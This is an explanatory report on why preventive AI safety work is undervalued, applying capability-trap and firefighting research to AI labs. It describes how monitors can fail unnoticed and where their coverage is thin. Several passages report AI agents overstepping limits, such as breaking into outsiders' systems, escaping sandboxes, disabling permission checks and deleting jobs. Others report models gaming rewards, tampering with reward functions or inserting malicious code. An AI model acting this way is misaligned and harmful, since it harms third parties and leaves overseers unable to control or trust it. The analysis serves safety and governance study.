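# Why preventive safety work is undervalued inside AI labs and how to fix the incentives

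## What preventive safety work is at an AI developer

Preventive safety work is done before harm occurs, to make it less likely. At companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, it includes monitoring the models' behavior, maintaining safety tests and removing known hazards. Aircraft maintenance, plant inspection and internal auditing at banks are older examples, and employers have often skimped on them. When prevention succeeds, no harm occurs, so a manager looking for savings may conclude that the work was unnecessary. AI developers can make the same mistake, though there is little evidence on how often they do.

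In an ordinary week, an engineer might notice on Monday that a hacking test, in which a model has to break into a dummy server, has given every model a score of zero since Thursday because the server is down. She restarts it, reruns the test and throws out the bad scores. On Wednesday two colleagues read through the agent sessions that an automated monitor has flagged (an agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself). Nearly all of them are harmless. On Friday someone checks the list of accounts that can reach the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and finds one that belongs to a tool the company retired in the spring. He deletes the account, though nobody has ever misused it.

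The tasks in this invented week are real. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after its models had broken into outsiders' computers during tests. In it, the company asks outside testers to confirm that a model can solve each challenge. An agent whose target isn't working often looks for another way in, beyond the limits of the exercise. The company also describes cutting the number of accounts with standing access to weights and customer data. About fifty agent sessions a week reach human reviewers at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report.

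### Monitoring, upkeep of evaluations, incident prevention

Monitoring means watching a model's actions in training, internal use or deployment to detect and stop harmful behaviour. It requires logs of what models wrote and did, computing power for another model to read them, and staff time to check what that model flags. Most sessions turn up nothing, and a short list needs a decision. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over its own coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately attacking the system to test it, and none reached the top level. That is around 46 a week, close to Anthropic's fifty, though the two companies probably use different thresholds. The monitor also caught everything that employees had reported on their own, which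 is only partly reassuring because the cases employees notice are likely to be the easy ones.

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Maintainers work on existing tests, using transcripts of models taking them, so that people can still trust the scores. Before each run, they check that the test environment has no open route to the internet and that the instructions state what is off limits to the model. They also repair broken tests. Even a test with nothing broken can stop being meaningful as models improve.

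The best public figure on the scale of the repairs concerns training tasks, which fail in much the same way as evals. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards based on an automatic score. Each task and its scoring are together called an environment. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and, in that time, flagged over 10% of the environments in use. The faults ranged from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept bad environments in training too long.

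Incident prevention means making changes that remove a known or suspected hazard, such as an account with too much access or a weakness in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several such changes under the heading of blocking interventions, including protection of the model weights, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers, which are automatic filters that can stop an agent mid-task.

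From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against dangerous biology requests did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off their logging, so no warning could reach a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that none of them showed concerning misuse. As far as anyone can tell, the company removed a serious hazard before it hurt anyone, so whoever found the setting cannot name an attack that the repair stopped.

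### Upkeep and safety research

Preventive work includes the recurring upkeep of monitors, access lists and written procedures, as well as evals. At Anthropic, old instructions that nobody had revisited led an agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. No monitor covered the helpers, so staff found out from the missing jobs.

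Safety research differs from preventive safety work, even when the same people do both. Research aims to produce something new, and the result usually has a name and a list of authors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which has nine authors, introduced a method in which Claude, Anthropic's model, rates the safety of each conversation right after replying. On one model, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Someone now has to measure those percentages again on every new model and adjust the method as the people who misuse Claude change their habits, and even if they do this perfectly, the figures will only stay the same.

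The line between research and upkeep is not sharp. A monitor begins as research and becomes upkeep soon after it goes live, and research can also reduce the upkeep needed. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to improve as models do, because the monitored model also does the monitoring. But research and upkeep produce very different visible output. On Anthropic's *Alignment* page, which presents the team that studies and shapes its models' behaviour, the three articles shown under evaluation and oversight are two investigations of things that had already gone wrong and one theory of how models take on a character. A page for outside readers is weak evidence about pay or promotion, but it does show which work takes a form that a company can display.

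In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count both keeping machines working and following procedures, even when they seem unnecessary, as maintenance. They argue that organisations don't value either very highly and tend to leave both out of their risk calculations. They add that people who do maintenance often notice weak early signs of trouble. If so, an organisation that cuts maintenance also loses information about the effects of the cut.

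### Staff, computing power and time

Preventive work needs staff, computing power and time before launch, and so does everything else at an AI developer.

Staffing is the easiest part of preventive safety work to follow from outside. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by the end of November the company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the groups that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others.

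Safety work also uses computing power, which is harder to see. Every session that a monitor reads takes some. Anthropic's monitors cover a quarter of the consequential actions of its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Raising the second rate to a quarter would mean reading 125 times as much of that traffic. Correcting a mistake can also use up computing power. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to game its rewards.

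Time before launch may be the hardest of the three to give up. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

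Senior managers who are also responsible for the release schedule usually divide up these resources. Amodei, for example, announced the delay and the November transfers. The spring effort is a partial exception, because Anthropic's security team directed it and could override other work, including research. Safety staff normally have less power than that, if Kroll and colleagues are right that AI companies set goals that reward releases and growth while safety reviewers have no veto.

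The large transfers may show that a developer will commit resources to prevention, or that it had to catch up because it had committed too few earlier. Anthropic's explanation, that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, fits either reading.

### What "undervalued" means

It is easy to say that a company undervalues safety in a way that no fact could ever contradict. A testable version looks at the next unit of work. Preventive work is undervalued if one more unit of it, say another engineer-month, would avert more expected harm than it costs, and the developer still does not fund it or does not reward the people who do it. If the unit costs c, and lowers the probability of a harm of size H by Δp, it is worth having when

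Δp × H > c.

The cost c includes whatever the engineer would otherwise have built and any delay to a launch. Total spending doesn't show whether a developer is funding the right safety work. A developer can spend a great deal on safety and still turn down a cheap repair that would do a lot of good. It can also spend too much. If reviewers already catch everything that matters by reading fifty sessions a week, paying them to read a hundred would be a waste.

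Δp is hard to estimate because nobody observes the harm that did not happen. A developer can sometimes get evidence about it by deliberately leaving the work out. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or quality reviews had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. This is decent evidence that screening environments prevents misbehavior. However, it doesn't show how much an engineer-month of screening reduces the risk, and training on only faulty environments is far worse than training on a normal mix with a few left in.

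Estimating H also requires deciding whose harm to count. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer-month costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by a tenth of a percentage point. That averts $100,000 of expected harm, so the work is worthwhile for society. But if only $30 million of the damage would fall on the company, through lost sales, lawsuits and repairs, the company would spend $50,000 to save an expected $30,000. A manager who refused would be acting in the company's financial interest. If the company's share were $80 million, the expected saving would be $80,000, and refusing would be a management error.

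Better promotion rules, measurement and budgets can correct a management error. They do much less when the company has correctly calculated its own gains and losses but outsiders bear the harm. In that case, something has to make the company bear the loss itself.

People outside AI developers bear some of the risk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models had internet access, and their usual safeguards were off. In ten runs they acted against real targets, and in the worst case an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteers who maintain such projects have no say in how many hours an AI developer spends on containment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that the people most affected by these systems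 have little ability to scrutinise them.

Courts can shift part of the loss back to the developer. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but does not think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both counts because "The incentives do not line up." The simplest reason for this mismatch is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has the least reason to count the full loss from the largest disasters. Competition adds to the mismatch, and Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

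Preventive work can also benefit the company that does it. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced the six-week delay, but one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence.

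### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on how organisations treat preventive work comes from other industries. Kroll and colleagues draw on the Challenger space shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX, Chernobyl and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They also use the USS Scorpion, a submarine lost after the US Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. Their remarks about incentives inside AI companies are much briefer, and no official inquiry supports them.

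AI developers publish little about their internal incentives, such as who gets promoted, how large a monitoring team is, and what share of computing power it receives. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power and the records of internal decisions among the non-public information that a proper auditor would need. Outside reviewers have often had to work without such information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, was based only on the company's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, the reviewers did not change their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. Even the six-week delay is hard to judge from outside. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked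 whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have moved on to the next stage anyway.

Much of the public information about preventive safety work comes from Anthropic, because it has published long accounts of its own failures. Companies that publish less may have the same weaknesses without reporting them, so these accounts are no reason to think Anthropic's prevention is worse.

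"Capability" has different meanings in AI and in the older research on maintenance. In this report, the word on its own has only its AI meaning, which is what a model can do, such as write software or find a security flaw. Management researchers use it for how much good output an organisation gets from an hour of work, which this report always calls "process capability". A developer's models can get stronger while its process capability falls because staff spend more of the day on faults that earlier upkeep would have caught. The management term "capability trap" refers to process capability. In this trap, pressure for output crowds out upkeep, process capability declines, and the pressure grows.

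## How cutting upkeep raises output first and lowers it later

The idea of a capability trap came from a puzzle about quality programmes. In the 1980s many American companies adopted total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects. Later studies found that companies that took it seriously outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than a tenth of the thousand largest American firms had a well-developed programme. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, concluded that the methods were seldom at fault. People under pressure for output had no time to use them, partly because they had skipped upkeep earlier.

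The explanation has four feedback loops, illustrated here with a hypothetical team that runs an AI developer's safety tests. The team's output is test results that the company can rely on when deciding whether to release a model. Its process capability is the number of reliable results it produces per hour of work. Its upkeep is repairing test environments, reading transcripts, and recording what changed and why.

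### The four loops

Each loop starts when managers get less output than they want. Repenning and Sterman rarely found a process without this shortfall. Most organisations are slow to hire people or buy equipment, so managers usually have to get more out of their existing teams.

The obvious response to falling behind is to work harder. Our team has to report on a new model by Friday and is behind, so people stay late and rerun failed tests by hand, which immediately narrows the gap. Engineers call this a balancing loop because the gap triggers a response that reduces it. Managers can drive it by asking for overtime or, more subtly, by checking on people more often. At one company in the study, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines on the factory floor, and everyone understood that the machines had to stay busy. But working 20% longer each week produces perhaps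 20% more output, and only for as long as people keep working the extra hours.

The team could also work smarter. For example, someone could write a check that raises an alarm when a test server fails, so the team no longer has to throw out a weekend of meaningless scores. This loop is balancing too, but it is slow and uncertain. Improving the yield of simple machines takes a few months, while improving something as complex as product development can take several years. Some attempts achieve nothing because people identify the wrong cause.

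People have only so many hours, so working harder eventually leaves less time for working smarter. This creates a reinforcing loop, called Reinvestment, that amplifies whatever is already happening. If tests break because nobody maintained them, the team spends its repair time on reruns, and more tests break. A manager at an electronics plant described the same loop to Repenning and Sterman. Supervisors were too busy keeping the line going to do preventive maintenance. Because the line was unpredictable, they kept large stocks of half-finished parts, so a fault could go unnoticed until many bad parts had piled up. By then they were too far behind schedule to look for the cause. The loop can also work in a team's favor, because a team whose tests rarely break has time to improve them further.

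The remaining loop, shortcuts, explains why the bad direction is so common. Skipping upkeep frees hours immediately, while process capability falls only later. A supervisor who puts off maintenance therefore gets a grace period with more output and lower costs. At a carmaker, engineers were supposed to put reusable designs into a shared library called the bookshelf. Engineers who skipped this step finished their own projects sooner, but the company never got a useful library. On the test team, someone might change how a test is scored without recording the reason, or sign off results without reading the transcripts, and the report would still go out on Friday.

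Shortcuts and reinvestment together create the trap. Skipping upkeep closes this week's output gap, but the gap reopens some months later, when the team has fewer hours to spare.

Sensible people keep choosing the shortcut for fairly ordinary reasons. Repenning and Sterman (2002) studied the carmaker's electronics division in more detail in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*. Everyone can see defective parts on the floor, but the machine fault that produces them is hidden. An extra hour of production gives a predictable result, while an hour of improvement may give none. People also like to recover money already spent on defective goods, which prevention cannot do. Bosses can also easily check a launch date, and one engineer said that "the only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch."

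### A worked example

Two equations are enough to show the pattern:

output = process capability × working hours

next month's process capability = (1 − erosion rate) × this month's process capability + gain × upkeep hours

Working hours are the hours left in the week after upkeep. Repenning and Sterman also describe output as hours worked multiplied by output per hour. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) uses a continuous version of the second equation, in which effort builds process capability, which wears away without it.

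The numbers here are hypothetical. Each person works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on upkeep. Process capability starts at 1, erodes by 5% a month and gains 0.005 a month for each weekly hour of upkeep. Ten hours add 0.05 a month, which offsets the erosion, so process capability stays at 1. Each person's weekly output is process capability times the remaining 30 hours, so it stays at 30.

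Now the manager cuts upkeep to 4 hours. Each person has 36 working hours, and output rises to 36. But 4 hours of upkeep add only 0.02 a month to process capability, which is less than the team is losing. Capability falls towards 0.4, the level at which a 5% loss equals the 0.02 gained. Output drops below 30 seven months after the cut and eventually approaches 0.4 × 36 = 14.4, less than half of what it was before the cut.

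| Months after the cut | Weekly output, 5% erosion | Weekly output, 10% erosion and double the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| 7 | 29.5 | 24.7 |
| 12 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| 24 | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| Long run | 14.4 | 14.4 |

In the right-hand column both the erosion and the gain are twice as large, so 10 hours of upkeep would still have held output at 30. After the cut, output falls below 30 in month 4 instead of month 7. Repenning and Sterman note that improvements don't last as long in organisations where products and people change quickly. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months is probably closer to the right-hand column, though the 10% figure, like the 5%, is invented.

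A manager who looks at total output would take longer to notice. With 5% erosion, the team's total after twelve months is still about 3% higher than it would have been without the cut, and it falls behind only after fifteen months. Someone who takes credit for the cut and changes jobs after a year leaves with a good record.

This pattern is called better-before-worse. The damage is hard to repair because recovery follows the reverse pattern, worse-before-better. Suppose that after a year the team goes back to 10 hours of upkeep. Output immediately drops from about 26 to about 22, because six hours have moved from production to upkeep and process capability has not yet recovered. The team does not produce more than it would have under continued neglect until the fifth month after the change. Rahmandad and colleagues point out that an owner who sees such a drop cannot tell whether the manager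 is investing or is bad at the job. Anthropic accepted such a drop when it froze changes to its training environments, but a team leader with a launch on Friday may not be able to.

So far the manager has chosen the hours of upkeep, but for people caught in the trap, upkeep gets whatever hours are left over. Suppose process capability is back at 1, erosion is 5%, and the manager raises the output target from 30 to 32. The team puts as many hours into production as the target requires, which leaves 8 for upkeep. That is too few to hold process capability at 1, so the next month the team needs slightly more production hours and has 7.7 left for upkeep. By month 6 it has 5.2, and by month 10 less than one. The team meets the target every month through month 10, then misses it in month 11 even with no hours going to upkeep.

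The original increase was only 7%. If the manager had asked for 28, the same rule would have given the team 12 hours for upkeep at first and slightly more each month after. The reinvestment loop can run in either direction, and there is a tipping point somewhere between recovery and decline.

### Why managers draw the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman found that managers rarely worked out that cutting upkeep lowers output later, even after a few rounds, and often drew the opposite lesson from experience. They call this mechanism the self-confirming attribution error.

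In their example, a manager needs the equivalent of six more productive hours per person per week and believes that staff are not working hard enough. Under pressure, each person gains two hours by taking shorter breaks and browsing the web less, and takes the other four from training, experiments and process improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth, cannot see where the hours came from, and attributes the whole rise to effort. The manager therefore overestimates the effect of pressure threefold and has what looks like good evidence that the staff were slacking.

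Months later, output falls again because process capability has declined. By then much else has changed, so the cut in upkeep is hard to identify as the cause, while the staff are easy to observe. The manager concludes that people are slacking again and puts more pressure on them. Psychologists call this the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of blaming a person's character when the situation is responsible.

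Staff can make the mistake harder to correct by hiding the shortcuts, because few people want to tell a boss that they cannot meet all their targets. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them concealed known faults in the hope that somebody else's would come out first. When managers eventually discover such concealment, they have real grounds for distrust, so a belief that was wrong at the start has become partly true because of the response to it. They then add status reports and checks that use up still more time.

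When the carmaker tried to speed up product development, the head of the division asked for a process that would raise throughput by 50% within two years, and the company launched many new projects in anticipation of the gain. Engineers had to learn new design software while doing their usual work. One described a team that worked from seven in the morning to eight at night, and many people worked through the Christmas holiday. When the programme disappointed, its leaders blamed poor discipline. One senior manager thought Western engineers lacked the rigour of Japanese and German ones, and wondered aloud whether the difference was hereditary. None of the engineers Repenning and Sterman interviewed believed the programme had materially changed their job.

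The same executive had earlier led a very successful programme in the division's factories, so a bad boss is not enough to explain this case. The earlier programme cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one. Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference between the two programmes mainly to delay. Making a product never took more than a month, while a development project took over three years. The factories therefore saw results quickly, and little else changed in the meantime that could have explained them.

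From this comparison they predict that the trap is more likely when improvement takes longer to pay off, when more things change during the wait, and when people and machines are busier. A safety-test team at an AI developer probably meets the conditions on change and workload, since models and tools can both be replaced in the months between a cut and its effects. The length of the delay must depend on the fault. Someone who checks will find a dead server within a day, but a test that has slowly become too easy could go unnoticed for several releases.

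Experiments support the claim about delay. Repenning and Sterman cite several in which people running simulated systems gave far too much weight to immediate benefits. In one, people fighting a simulated forest fire let their own headquarters burn down. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, participants ran a simulated service firm, and longer delays led them towards strategies with quick returns even when much better ones existed. Random variation in the results mattered far less. Experience does not reliably prevent such mistakes. Rahmandad and Gary (2020) found in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* that managers trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants did, and performed worse than them when the task did not fit those beliefs.

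### The evidence from other industries

Repenning and Sterman based the theory on over a dozen in-depth case studies, done over a decade in telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil, cars and recreational products. They used interviews, company records and direct observation, then built simulations of their findings. Their study of the carmaker used 64 formal interviews with 56 people. Interviewees could check their own quotations and challenge the written account, which the researchers changed only where further evidence could settle a factual dispute.

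This is good evidence of how the trap works but rather poor evidence of how common it is. The researchers picked the carmaker's two programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure. People described both programmes after they knew the outcomes, and there were few figures on the product development programme. Repenning and Sterman acknowledge the risk of hindsight and the difficulty of generalising from one company. Simulations do not remove these limits, because they show only that the four loops are enough to produce the curves, not whether a given organisation is on one.

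Most later empirical studies have focused on manufacturing and petrochemicals, according to *The Capability Trap*. *The Capability Trap* looks for the same pattern in foster care, mass transit, prisons and healthcare, but describes the pattern's wider reach as still a hypothesis. The best-known recoveries were at Du Pont's chemical plants and a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio. Lyneis and Sterman (2016), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, extended the idea to maintenance at a university.

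Software development is the closest comparison to work at an AI developer. In *Capability erosion dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) compared two software development organisations whose process capability diverged although their technology and organisation were similar. They explain the difference with a simulation in which well-meaning managers adjust the workload in small steps to find the best level, and systematically overshoot it. The better-before-worse pattern would explain the overshoot, because each small increase looks like an improvement at the time. The study compared only two organisations, so its evidence is limited.

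Some evidence seems to point the other way. In a survey by Graham and colleagues, 78% of senior executives admitted to giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. If the trap caught everyone who did this, most large companies would be in serious trouble. Yet Rahmandad and colleagues reviewed the accounting literature and report that most large-sample studies link meeting earnings targets with better performance. Gunny (2010), for instance, found that companies that cut research or overheads to raise their profits later earned higher returns on their assets. However, Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found lower returns over time among firms that used manipulation to narrowly beat their forecasts.

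Part of the explanation may be that well-run companies find it easier to meet targets. Rahmandad and colleagues offer another explanation. In their model, a company with plenty of process capability can trim investment in a bad quarter and recover, and the same habit becomes ruinous only when capability is below a threshold. If they are right, a test team that skips upkeep for one launch has probably done itself little harm, and the concern is with teams that skip it for every launch.

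### When neglect leaves output untouched

How well the factory model fits an AI developer depends on whether anyone needs the safety work in order to get a product out.

Some safety upkeep meets that condition. If a company will not release a model without certain test results, broken tests delay the release, and people notice. Neglected training environments can damage the model itself, and the developer may then have to discard some of its training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In these cases the four loops should work much as they do in a factory, and neglect will eventually reduce the output that managers count.

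Monitoring mostly fails the test. If nobody maintains the monitor that watches a company's coding agents, the agents write just as much code. Anthropic's contractors likewise kept working while the biology filters were off. In such cases, the hours of upkeep maintain the defences, whose state is not in the equation for output. Moving six of those hours to product work raises output from 30 to 36, as before, but output then stays at 36 while the chance of an accident grows.

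That chance is very hard to see from the record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that neglect triples the risk of a serious accident from 0.1% to 0.3% a month. Over two years, a company that keeps up its defences has about a 98% chance of no serious accident, and one that neglects them has about 93%, so managers at both will probably see none. By contrast, the factory manager in the table sees weekly output fall from 30 to about 21 over the same period.

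Neglected machines turn out visible scrap, but neglected safety work can even produce results that look like good news. If the server used in a hacking test is dead, a model scores zero, just as it would if it could not hack. A monitor that has stopped reading sessions raises no alarms, even when a session should trigger one.

The attribution error therefore takes a different form. Managers at the carmaker knew something was wrong but blamed the wrong people. A manager who has cut monitoring hours may see no problem to explain, because product output rose and no accident followed.

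## How last-minute rescues spread from one release to the next

When a team finds serious faults just before a launch, managers usually borrow people from whatever comes next. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) describes a large American maker of recreational products where one manager said, "We are a good fourth-quarter team." The company's Project X started late, after delays to another product left a gap in the range. The best engineers were still busy elsewhere, so the team rushed the planning and went straight to design. Early progress was so encouraging that marketing enlarged the project. A few months before launch, prototypes revealed serious flaws. Engineers worked almost without a break and carried parts to the testing stations by hand, and a vice-president joined the reviews. X launched on time with only minor faults.

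Firefighting is the unplanned use of people and money to fix problems found late. Repenning and colleagues concluded that earlier rescues had caused these emergencies, which managers usually blamed on suppliers or on customers who had changed their minds. A single busy year can start firefighting, which then passes the damage from one product to the next, whereas in the capability trap neglect wears down a single process over months.

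### Two products, one team

In their model, a company launches one product a year and develops each in two phases. In the first, staff find out what customers need, decide what the product will include and check that the technology works. In the second, they design and test it. The same people are therefore always finishing this year's product while preparing next year's.

When there are too few people, the product nearest launch gets them. Early work on the next product is easy to skip because engineers can start designing without it, but they then make more mistakes. Defects in this year's product therefore take people away from next year's, which reaches the design phase in worse shape and needs even more people. Like the reinvestment loop, this one can also run the other way, with fewer defects this year leaving more people for early work on next year's product.

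At an AI developer, early work on the next model might include vetting its training environments and writing tests for things the current model cannot yet do. Late work would be dealing with any problems found in the final safety tests.

Repenning and colleagues summarise the model in a phase plot, a graph that relates the share of early work completed this year to the share completed next year. If the company completes 60% this year, it completes about 75% next year and nearly 100% the year after. If it completes only 40%, it completes about 25% next year and eventually none. The tipping point, where next year's share equals this year's, is between these two starting points. Two companies with the same staff, tools and workload can end up at opposite extremes because one did slightly less early work at the start.

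Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figures. The hours below are invented to fit them, and the relationships are straight lines, whereas the formal model that Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, developed is more complicated. Suppose a team has 675 hours a year. Designing a product takes 500 hours if nothing goes wrong, and preparing the next one takes 100. If the team skipped all the early work on a product, repairing its defects takes another 250 hours, and if it skipped half, repairs take 125. Preparation gets whatever is left:

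hours left for early work = 675 − 500 − 250 × share of early work skipped last year

A team that did 60% of the early work last year needs 100 hours for repairs this year. That leaves 75 hours, enough for 75% of this year's early work, and the year after, it has more than the 100 hours needed to do all of it. A team that did 40% needs 150 hours for repairs and has 25 left, and a year later it has none. The tipping point is 50%, because repairs then take 125 hours and leave 50, enough to do 50% again.

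The tipping point exists only because repairing problems takes longer than preventing them. Here, each hour of skipped early work adds two and a half hours of repairs. If it added less than one hour, a team with enough time for a normal year would recover from any single bad year.

### Why a slightly larger overload does permanent damage

Repenning and colleagues then gave their simulated company extra work for one year. With 20% more work, it did less preparation and its defects rose, but it eventually recovered completely. With 25% more, it never recovered, even though the workload went back to normal the following year.

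The invented team behaves the same way. Its normal load is 600 hours, so a 20% overload adds 120 hours and leaves 55 for early work. That is just above the tipping point, and the share of early work rises to 63%, 81% and 100% over the next three years. A 25% overload adds 150 hours and leaves 25 for early work that year and none the next.

The larger overload also follows the better-before-worse pattern. When it begins, the team has already done the early work on the product nearest launch, so the team still delivers everything to a high standard that year. The defects appear later, when the workload is back to normal.

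The largest overload a company can survive depends on its utilisation, the share of its capacity it uses in a normal year. The table shows what happens to the invented team when managers change only the amount of design work.

| Design hours a year | Utilisation | Tipping point (share of early work) | One-year overload needed to tip the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 81% | 17% | 38% |
| 500 | 89% | 50% | 21% |
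| 550 | 96% | 83% | 6% |
| 575 | 100% | 100% | Any |

Once design hours rise from 500 to 550, an overload of just over 6% is enough to start the decline. Nobody sees any harm in the increase, because it looks like a sensible use of idle time and the team still finishes all its early work in a normal year. If 100% of the team's time is scheduled, any setback can start the decline.

The fieldwork behind the model lasted more than five years. It began with case studies at four companies, in cars, telecommunications, semiconductors and recreational products. One company then let the researchers examine three successive years of launches, and they interviewed every team that had completed a product. This is good evidence that rescues take people away from preparation, but the thresholds of 20% and 25% come from the simulation and could be very different at a real company.

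### Slack, early cancellation and replanning

Repenning and colleagues first recommend planning all projects together and keeping some slack, meaning staff, computing power or time left unassigned to handle surprises. Planning alone isn't enough, because one troubled project can still pull people from all the others.

They therefore also want companies to cancel badly prepared projects before design begins, because a company that cancels just before launch has already done most of the rescue work. They propose a strict rule that lets only a fixed number of projects enter the design phase each year and requires managers to cancel any whose early work is unfinished. Managers could not add projects at their discretion, because the researchers expect that managers would do so if allowed. The rule would also give project leaders a selfish reason to prepare properly, since they would otherwise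 lose their projects.

Some faults will still turn up late. If fixing them takes three more months of staff time, managers should reschedule every other project that needs those staff. The company behind Project X took engineers from other projects without changing those projects' schedules, so those projects also reached the design phase unprepared. Repenning and colleagues also recommend that managers stop rewarding last-minute rescues.

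The researchers found that three popular remedies either didn't help or made things worse. New tools take time to learn, which adds to the load on an already overloaded team. Fixing only the most important defects saves time at first, but customers find the others, which adds to the pressure on the next product. Postponing a troubled project doesn't help either, because the project keeps using people until it launches, and the following year the company has two products to finish instead of one. In *Why Firefighting Is Never Enough*, Black and Repenning (2001) tested the policies that one organisation was considering and found that they also did relatively little.

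When a company postpones a launch, it moves the launch into a year that already has one scheduled. Replanning reduces the workload in any given year because the company also moves the later launches or skips one.

The advice is hard to follow. Repenning and colleagues admit that telling companies to do fewer projects rarely has a noticeable effect, and that project leaders tend to exaggerate how far along their projects are. By their own reasoning, the company should probably have refused Project X, or cancelled it when the prototypes failed, despite an urgent need in the market. Few managers would welcome that conclusion, because Project X succeeded. Also, the evidence for cancelling early comes from simulations, which leave out most of the reasons people resist cancelling a project.

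### Release schedules at AI developers

AI developers work to much shorter schedules than the company in the model. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). If rescues do spread between releases, they could spread within months at AI developers. But a small update may need far less preparation than a new car, so the number of launches is a poor measure of the workload.

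David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Robinson's account fits the model rather well, since he blames the pace of launches rather than his colleagues, but it is one person's judgement and contains no figures on where staff spent their time.

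The available figures on time for safety testing are old. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter. Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks.

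Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, because automated tests can do in days what once took people months. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times also reported less thorough testing and fewer resources for reducing risks, so automation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the two-phase model, a company discovers its defects through late testing. If testers have less time, they find fewer defects, and managers take fewer people away from the next release. The schedule then looks healthier while more defects reach users. This resembles the useless remedy of fixing only some defects, except that nobody chooses which ones to leave. The report is good evidence of pressure on testing in 2025, but it cannot show whether OpenAI had passed a tipping point, and the company may work differently now.

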